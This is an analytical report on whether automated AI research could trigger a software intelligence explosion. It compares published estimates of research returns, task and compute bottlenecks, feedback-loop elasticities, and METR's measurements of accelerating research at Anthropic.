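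The ratio can also mislead if growth has not been steady. Suppose the true r is 1.2, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, and a field's staff had been growing 30 per cent a year but suddenly starts growing 2.36-fold a year (Tadepalli's rate). Two years later, efficiency would be growing by about 77 per cent a year and still speeding up. Anyone who calculated r at that point would get 0.66 and wrongly conclude that automated research would slow down. AI companies expanded very quickly after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so estimates that use recent data for both parts of the ratio could be too low.

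### The published estimates

Tadepalli compares his result with four earlier studies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied computer chess, where Yudkowsky's comparison had seemed to strongly favour better algorithms. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the rate at which efficiency doubled with the growth of research input in several fields. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. Davidson and Houlden's estimate was used in the simulation of how fast and large an intelligence explosion might be.

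| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

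Four of the five central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence that automated research would accelerate. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the estimates share data and methods. Two of them come entirely from computer vision, which Tadepalli's average also includes, and Tadepalli took his figure for OpenAI's staff from Ho and Whitfill. Four of the six ranges also extend well below 1. The ranges are not directly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others partly reflect the researchers' judgement.

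Chess has the only central estimate below 1, so Deep Rybka's victory over Deep Blue's hardware is compatible with returns too low for acceleration. The chess estimate provides little direct evidence about language models, because returns could easily differ between a game with fixed rules and a technology that people use for thousands of tasks.

### What counts as research input

Much of the disagreement over r comes from its denominator, the growth in research effort. Staff at leading companies has more than doubled each year, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector has grown about 23 per cent a year. Using the slower rate in Tadepalli's calculation would raise r from 1.07 to about 4.4.

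The right count of researchers depends on where the improvements came from. If one company's researchers made them all, it is that company's staff. If researchers in many places contributed, and companies built on each other's published methods, the relevant workforce is larger and may have grown more slowly. In either case, staff are hard to match to results, because a company's headcount includes people who do no research and the efficiency figures often come from models that other organisations built.

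Researchers also need chips for experiments. Ho and Whitfill tried counting both researchers and computing as inputs, giving computing about two thirds of the weight because it makes up about two thirds of research spending. Computing spending grew 3.7-fold a year, so total input grew at a logarithmic rate of about 1.15 instead of 0.86. Tadepalli's r would then fall from just high enough to allow acceleration to 0.80, which is too low.

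AI is becoming another input to research. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending, but they have almost no data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If researchers leave out this kind of growth, they credit human work with gains that AI helped to produce and overestimate r.

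### How fast software improves

The top of the fraction is even less certain, partly because nobody measures algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of the improvement in models came from additional training compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. Suppose last year's methods would have needed twelve times last year's training compute to match a new model. If the company used four times last year's compute, its algorithms became three times as efficient, but if it used only 1.2 times, they became ten times as efficient. Companies have published little about training compute since 2024, so even a careful outsider could misjudge how much was used, and therefore how much the algorithms improved.

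Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves vary, partly because they measure different things. For pretraining alone, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Another study they cite puts the gain at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, because some improvements work much better at large scale. For everything that goes into a finished model, including training after pretraining, they cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

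Price data don't resolve this. The price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. Tadepalli warns that those figures partly reflect cheaper hardware and changes in how companies set prices. They also reflect savings from additional training. A company can train a small model for longer, or train it on a larger model's answers, and then run it very cheaply. Doing so doesn't require a new discovery, and the company couldn't keep doing it with training compute fixed. Tadepalli uses a figure of 3.22-fold, which is adjusted for hardware and comes from a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025.

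Longer records have wide margins of error too. The 8.4-month halving time for pretraining comes from one of the larger datasets available, 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, but its 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, the slow end gives an r of 0.68 and the fast end gives 2.15. This range covers most of the disagreement in the table, although it reflects uncertainty in the halving time alone.

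### Three times a year or ten

The effect on r is easy to see by holding research input fixed and changing only the rate of efficiency growth:

| Efficiency growth per year | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and experimental compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 3-fold | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.46 | 1.09 |
| 10-fold | 2.68 | 2.00 |

If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, the answer depends on whether experimental compute counts as an input. At 10-fold, r is at least 2 either way. Tadepalli's simulations are also sensitive to the rate of efficiency growth. None of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce a software intelligence explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. An explosion in his model also requires AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent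 of his uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

The same number can reverse Cunningham and colleagues' judgement that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. Their test applies to research as companies do it now, with people still involved, so r is only one of three factors. They measure how capable models are with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Progress sustains itself if:

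r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is their estimate of how many index points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold (one natural-log unit). They assume that efficiency and research input both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. At that value, each additional index point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

One estimate of the actual gain is about 9 per cent in engineers' productivity for each point that a model's score rises. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent multiply to roughly four. The feedback is too weak because the gain per point is below 15 per cent.

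If efficiency grows 10-fold a year and nothing else changes, r becomes 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 per cent. The estimated gain of 9 per cent would then exceed the required gain, so progress would already be self-sustaining. The same conclusion follows for any efficiency growth rate above roughly 7-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the 10-fold estimate but use only the lower one in their calculation.

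There are two reasons to doubt the more dramatic result. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be a gain of only about 4 per cent per point, which fails the test at either rate of efficiency growth.

The 10-fold rate also fits poorly with the 6.5 in the same formula. Together they imply that better algorithms alone add about 15 index points a year. Claude Opus 4.8 came out more than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so algorithms would explain nearly all of the 16-point difference between them, or more than all of it, leaving almost nothing for additional training compute. Either efficiency has grown more slowly than 10-fold a year, or each gain in efficiency adds fewer points than the 6.5 implies, which would make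 the test harder to pass. Companies could help determine which by publishing how much compute they have used to train their models since 2024.

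## Feedback while people still do part of the research

Most of the calculations so far begin when AI does all of the research. No company has reached that point. Even at Anthropic, Claude leads only about a quarter of the work, and people still choose most of the problems. Starting from full automation can hide how much the remaining human work slows research. It can also lead people to overlook the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR (2026) found this second mistake in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

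Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold back the rest. (This is the economist Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of the Jones law.)

### How far the remaining tasks hold back the rest

Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code and half deciding what to test. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, she gets through her work about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, she would work only twice as fast. So Anthropic's staff could be right that AI speeds up some of their work 12-fold, even though the company's models improve only about twice as fast.

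Tadepalli has a general formula for this limit. If L is the number of human researchers, α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and AI labour is unlimited, then:

maximum research = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, no amount of extra work on one task can replace missing work on another. If AI does 80 per cent of the tasks, the human researchers can all move to the remaining 20 per cent and do five times as much work on them. Research then rises at most fivefold, however many AI researchers the company runs.

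At a σ of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the same 80 per cent allows a rise of up to about 62-fold. At this value, extra AI work can partly replace scarce human work. For example, if people are slow to judge which experiments are promising, AI could run many more of them and see which ones succeed. At a σ of 1 or more, the rise has no ceiling.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most that research can rise if σ is 0 | Most that research can rise if σ is 0.61 |
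|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 62-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 366-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | about 134,000-fold |

A real company would get much less than this, because its AI labour is limited. In the 62-fold case, AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff raises research only about 32-fold, and 1,000 times the staff raises it about 52-fold.

The ceiling is also very sensitive to σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI. GATE's range goes up to 0.83, which would raise the ceiling from 62-fold to about 13,000-fold. So even if we knew exactly what share of tasks AI can do today, we could not work out from it how much AI could speed up research. It is more useful to ask whether the ceiling rises fast enough that it does not limit the speed-up.

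### Why capability and efficiency both have to grow

The ordinary Jones law adds all research effort into a single number. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the law, enough copies of a mediocre AI model could likewise replace a brilliant one.

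His model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do. Doing a familiar task better counts as efficiency here, although most people would call it capability. A software intelligence explosion requires both to grow fast enough.

If AI continues to do only 80 per cent of the tasks, cheaper AI labour brings research closer to the 62-fold limit but never past it. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so with efficiency gains alone, progress eventually slows. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that don't improve come to determine the pace of the whole.

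Greater AI capability alone cannot keep increasing research output. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of another 400. When AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks, the company can spread this labour evenly across all of them and do five times as much research as the people could alone. If AI then learns another 15 per cent of the tasks, the company still has only 500 researchers' worth of labour, so its research doesn't increase. With a fixed stock of chips, the AI workforce can grow only if AI becomes more efficient.

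Each kind of progress has its own returns parameter:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research input)

The efficiency returns are the r from the previous section, which Tadepalli puts at 1.07. The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Both have to be above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate without limit even though people always keep some share of the tasks, as long as that share shrinks fast enough.

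### Turning time horizons into a share of tasks

Nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 categories but released only the totals. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human share of the research is shrinking. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

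1. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Some of that growth came from additional training compute, which a software intelligence explosion has to do without. An outside estimate credits software with 46 per cent of it, leaving 0.89 a year.
3. A longer horizon automates more work, but how much depends on how many working hours go into long tasks. Among METR's tasks of more than four hours, the share of hours in tasks above a given length falls by about 60 per cent each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. The human share shrinks at a rate of 1.16 a year, fast enough to go from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent in twelve months.
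4. Research input has grown at 0.86 a year, and 0.86 × (1 − 0.61) is about 0.34. Dividing 1.16 by this gives capability returns of 3.45, before rounding.

At that value, each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling about 11-fold, when only a doubling is necessary.

The third step has the weakest support. Tadepalli fits the distribution to 15 tasks, none with a measured length above 18.5 hours. When he includes tasks between one and four hours long, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30 per cent of the remaining work instead of 60. He also assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. METR's tasks have a clearly defined scope and automatic scoring, but choosing a research direction has neither. An AI that can write a week's worth of code might still be bad at an hour-long decision about which project to drop. If people are essential for some tasks of every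 length, the human share will stop shrinking and the capability condition will eventually fail.

Within the model, though, the capability estimate could be off by a fair amount and still exceed 1. Setting σ to zero lowers it from 3.45 to 1.35, and using the less favourable distribution of task lengths instead lowers it to 1.37. Making both changes lowers it to 0.53.

To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of inputs. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, the capability condition alone in 37 per cent, the efficiency condition alone in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The 49 per cent figure depends on the input ranges, which he chose to cover the published evidence, and he says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion.

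He is more confident in another result, that the efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. If this is right, slow growth in the amount of AI labour is more likely to prevent an explosion than the tasks that AI can't do. At his central estimates, a fall of about 6 per cent in the efficiency returns would be enough to prevent one. But Tadepalli leaves out experimental compute, so the model can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the process first. He also counts superhuman judgement about what to research only as an efficiency gain, which could understate how explosive progress might become.

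### The feedback as a chain of three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues do not need a list of tasks, because they trace the effect of an improvement through a feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Each of these three links has an elasticity, and the strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates without any more people or chips.

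This is the test from the previous section, and with r at 1 it reads:

1 × e × 6.5 > 1

Here e is the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the slope of a line relating models' scores on the index to the logarithm of their training compute. Because the slope measures only the effect of training compute, Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as the same gain in compute. This may be wrong, because some algorithmic improvements work much better in large models than in small ones.

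Progress sustains itself if e is above about 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence for the value of e, but the engineers reported a fourfold gain over 16 points, which implies an e of about 0.09. The strength of the loop is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

A loop of this strength can still speed up progress a lot. Suppose an outside source, such as new staff, makes algorithms 1 per cent better. The feedback adds another 0.59 per cent, then 0.34, then 0.2 and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. If staff and chips keep growing as before, capabilities would eventually improve about 2.4 times as fast as without the feedback. A loop of strength s multiplies the long-run pace by 1 ÷ (1 − s), so a strength of 0.5 doubles it and a strength of 0.9 raises it tenfold. At any strength below 1, the speed-up eventually levels off, and progress would slow down if the outside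 inputs stopped growing.

Another way to estimate e, the strength of the loop, is to multiply the value of a smarter AI researcher, measured in extra copies, by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite work implying that a one-point gain is worth as much as running roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If the gain is worth 30 per cent more copies, AI researchers would have to account for just over half of all research spending for the loop to sustain itself. If it is worth 15 per cent more, even a company that spent its whole research budget on them would fall slightly short. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, although OpenAI's 100-fold increase in computing for internal coding suggests that it is rising quickly. If the share were 10 per cent, e would be only 0.1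 to 0.2.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, but averaging it over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the latest eight points, each would have added about 19 per cent, above the threshold. In a note for METR, two of the paper's co-authors describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

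A loop above 1 today might not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of the system than others. For example, if a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can double its speed once but can't make it any faster after that.

### Low-hanging fruit

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) centers on this kind of one-off gain. It compares research to picking apples from a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) pick quickly and cheaply but reach only the lower branches.

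Suppose there are 100 possible improvements to some algorithm, and the agents can find the 60 easy ones but not the 40 hard ones. People have already found half of each, leaving 30 easy ones and 20 hard ones. The agents find the 30 within days. Running them for another week, or running twice as many, finds no more. The company then goes back to relying on people, who find the same percentage of the remaining improvements each month as before. The agents have moved the research forward but haven't made it permanently faster. The next jump comes when a new model can find some of the remaining hard improvements.

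Some of the evidence fits this well. In a public contest to train a model to the level of GPT-2 fastest, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Two improvements made with AI reduced the time by only about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Muon, a training method that people invented during the contest, reduced it by 21 per cent, and several companies have since adopted it for much larger models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work on a similar problem for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11 per cent. Karpathy said the gains were real but not groundbreaking research.

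Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent in March 2026 could advance a well-studied algorithm by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before it got stuck. Newer models can presumably do more. The apple-picking model also gives a reason to be cautious about large speed-ups on fixed exercises, such as the 52-fold gain Claude achieved on training code. An agent that starts from code with many easy improvements left will make far more progress than one working on code that experts have already optimised.

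The jumps could still turn into self-sustaining acceleration if the improvements that agents find help to build the next generation of agents. Each doubling of the agents' time horizon, as METR measures it, would have to produce more than one doubling in the next generation. This depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current agents can find, and nobody has a good way to count them. Tadepalli adds that the model assumes AI labour is abundant, so it omits the efficiency condition that he considers the more likely obstacle.

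### Is AI already accelerating research?

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic has chosen a twofold speed-up as a warning line. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one.

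Anthropic was less sure in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version of the same risk report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the unpublished data that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning line.

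The newest measurement is METR's November estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi compares this estimate with Anthropic's own recent figures, which were at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku because it includes newer, unreleased models. It also surprised some well-informed people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

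Two months earlier, Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist, had reached a very different conclusion. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, returns are diminishing, further acceleration would take exponentially more computing and money, and AI progress had not yet visibly sped up.

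METR's findings are strong evidence against the last of these, at least for Anthropic. Naam was relying on public information, and thezvi notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the public models alone. The case for a lasting acceleration relies heavily on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Outsiders had no access to those models' results in September and still can't check them.

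We can also compare the two estimates directly if Naam's figure refers to the same kind of loop strength as Cunningham and colleagues' product. A loop that must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach 1 has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the long-run pace by only 11 to 25 per cent. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, so a doubled pace would include an increase of about 80 per cent from AI alone. Only the bottom of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 times, is close to the increase implied by Naam's estimate.

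METR's number could be too high for several reasons. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Infobae reports that METR also acknowledges that growth may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, the period it uses for comparison. According to Lorica, other causes probably mattered more than AI when the speed-up began in late 2025. Rodriguez says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but that METR doesn't think these explain why it has lasted.

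In a separate argument that Noahpinion also describes, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This is compatible with METR's finding, because a company whose budget grows fast enough can speed up while paying more for each step. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies to the sceptics that AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and that AI research is similar enough for the same thing to happen there. Unlike checking a proof, however, testing an idea in AI research often requires a warehouse full of chips.

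A loop on either side of the threshold could produce the doubling that METR found. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace and then level off, while one with a strength above 1 would pass through a doubling as it kept accelerating. The apple-picking model offers a third explanation, in which each new AI model brings a one-off gain and frequent releases make these jumps look like a steady climb. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, responding to the findings, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

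If the pace levels off at about double, that would suggest the weaker loop. If it keeps climbing, that would suggest a stronger loop or one that strengthens with each new model. METR found no sign that a major shortage of computing, data or new algorithms would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the eleven weeks.

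## Computing power as an input to AI research

Tadepalli's model, like most of the others so far, leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments. If better software lets a company run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips, each has only a tenth as much compute for experiments. This is the compute bottleneck argument, a common economic objection to a software intelligence explosion.

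Its strength depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, again measures this, but here it is between research labour and experimental compute rather than between research tasks.

### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Suppose research output depends equally on labour, L, and experimental compute, E. Economists usually describe such a case with this formula:

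research output = (½ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose E and L both start at 1, so output is also 1, and L then rises to 10 while E stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the exponents inside and outside the brackets are both −1, and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even with infinitely many researchers, the 0.05 would fall to zero and output would reach only 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × L, so output rises to 3.2 and has no ceiling as L grows. If σ is 2, output rises to 4.3.

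| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

Software progress could speed up greatly even if σ is below 1, though it could not keep accelerating indefinitely. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the case where σ is 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software improve about 30 times as fast.

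Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when acceleration could continue without limit. They assume that better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. In terms of the returns parameter r, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the models without experiments.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. With equal weights, r has to be above 2.
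- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so ideas would have to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a human team of constant size would then already be accelerating.

Equal weights may also give labour too much weight. Ho and Whitfill based their two-thirds weight for computing on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. On those figures, computing's share is 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, and adding share-based pay and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75 per cent, and Ho and Whitfill took the middle. With a weight of two thirds and a σ of 1, r has to be above 3. Their estimate for language models, 1.89, becomes 0.63 when multiplied by labour's one-third weight, and all their other estimates also fall below 1 after this adjustment. With the same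 weight and a σ of 0.5, unlimited labour would raise research output by only half.

### What wages and chip prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from AI companies' past choices. When engineers become more expensive relative to chips, a company will buy more chips per employee, and the increase will be larger the more easily it can replace engineers with chips. If wages double relative to computing prices, compute per employee should rise by a factor of 2^σ, which is 1.4 if σ is 0.5 and 4 if σ is 2.

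The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024, which gives fewer than 30 yearly observations. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, and computing prices from the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. Wages came from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports.

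In the baseline calculation, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58. At that value, doubling the relative price of labour would raise compute per employee sixfold, and AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Researchers may need a number of experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than a quantity of computing, and each of those experiments takes more computing as the models grow. With experiments as the input, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

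Both of these opposite answers come from the same history, in which labour's share of research spending fell. Computing was getting much cheaper relative to wages, so if computing is the input, companies were shifting their spending towards the cheaper option, as they would if substitution were easy. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages. If experiments are the input, companies were spending a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

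The frontier estimate stays close to or below zero in every check that Whitfill and Wu report. The baseline estimate is less stable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, with a margin of error that includes 1, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating computing prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. The difference between 0.89 and 1 might hardly matter for the next few years, since with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is more than 300-fold.

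The paper does not choose between the two versions. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should barely change the estimate. Instead, the estimate drops from 2.58 to about zero. The paper also raises the possibility that something else could have increased both wages and compute per employee, such as researchers getting better at using chips. Using local wages for skilled workers to address this made little difference.

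Research compute is the least reliable of their figures, because companies rarely publish it. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact ratio doesn't affect the results as long as it is constant. But a constant ratio means that every company could run the same number of frontier experiments in every year, which is the quantity the frontier version is about. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the calculation, so that version's nearly perfect fit is only weak evidence for it.

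Even perfect data from this period would not directly show how research progresses when compute per researcher falls sharply, as it would in a software intelligence explosion. No leading company has tried doing research under those conditions. Companies were adding chips faster than staff, and the world's stock of AI chips is still growing about 3.3-fold a year.

### How developers divide their chips

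Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10 per cent, went on the final training runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for trial runs in preparation for these, other experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. Epoch AI based this split on press reports of OpenAI's total computing costs and its own estimates of what the final runs cost.

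This is very different from Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research used a third as much computing as training. Much of the gap probably comes from how training is defined, since a company may well record its trial runs as training. The pattern doesn't seem unique to OpenAI. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computing for experiments than for final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, even though they can learn from what larger companies have already tried.

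Companies evidently consider experiments very valuable. But they made these choices when nearly all research labour was human and expensive, so we can't tell from the figures how they would divide their chips if AI labour were cheap.

OpenAI has begun to use more of its computing power for AI labour. *GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that AI coding's share of the company's research compute rose 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Over the same period, OpenAI's internal use of AI agents grew about 22-fold, measured by the amount of text they processed. OpenAI cautions that such figures do not measure research progress on their own.

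The direction of this shift could eventually indicate how easily labour and experiments substitute for each other. If they are hard to substitute, a company whose AI researchers become more efficient should move chips from the researchers to experiments. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and a company begins with half its chips on AI researchers and half on experiments. When the researchers become ten times as efficient, the company does best to move about half of their chips to experiments. Research output then rises 2.3-fold, compared with 1.8-fold if the company keeps the original split, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. If σ is above 1, the company should put more chips into AI researchers as they improve.

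OpenAI has shifted chips towards running AI researchers, which is consistent with a σ above 1. But this is weak evidence, because any company would run more AI researchers when they first become useful, whatever the value of σ. If OpenAI shifted chips back over the next few years while AI kept improving, that would be a much clearer sign of a bottleneck.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

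A fixed stock of chips could also limit progress by restricting the compute available for training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions had made training more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

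Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without certain inventions and measured how much more computing the models without them needed to reach the same performance. Most inventions made less than a twofold difference. Together, the inventions they tested reduced the computing needed 7.9-fold compared with an LSTM, the type of neural network that was standard for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the gains partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for inventions they could not test, the total gain at small scale stays below 100-fold.

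Most of the missing progress seems to come from two changes whose benefits grow with model size. The larger was the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extending this trend to a typical 2023 training budget gives a 352-fold advantage. The second change, a better rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, gives another 3.7-fold gain at that scale. The remaining inventions give a 2.6-fold gain, which brings the combined gain to about 3,360-fold.

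The Transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage kept growing as companies trained larger models. Much of what looks like steady invention could therefore be the effect of spending more on an existing invention. Developers with more chips would also have gained more from it. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture of experts" models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. A series of ever-larger models of this kind appears to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, with no improvement over time.

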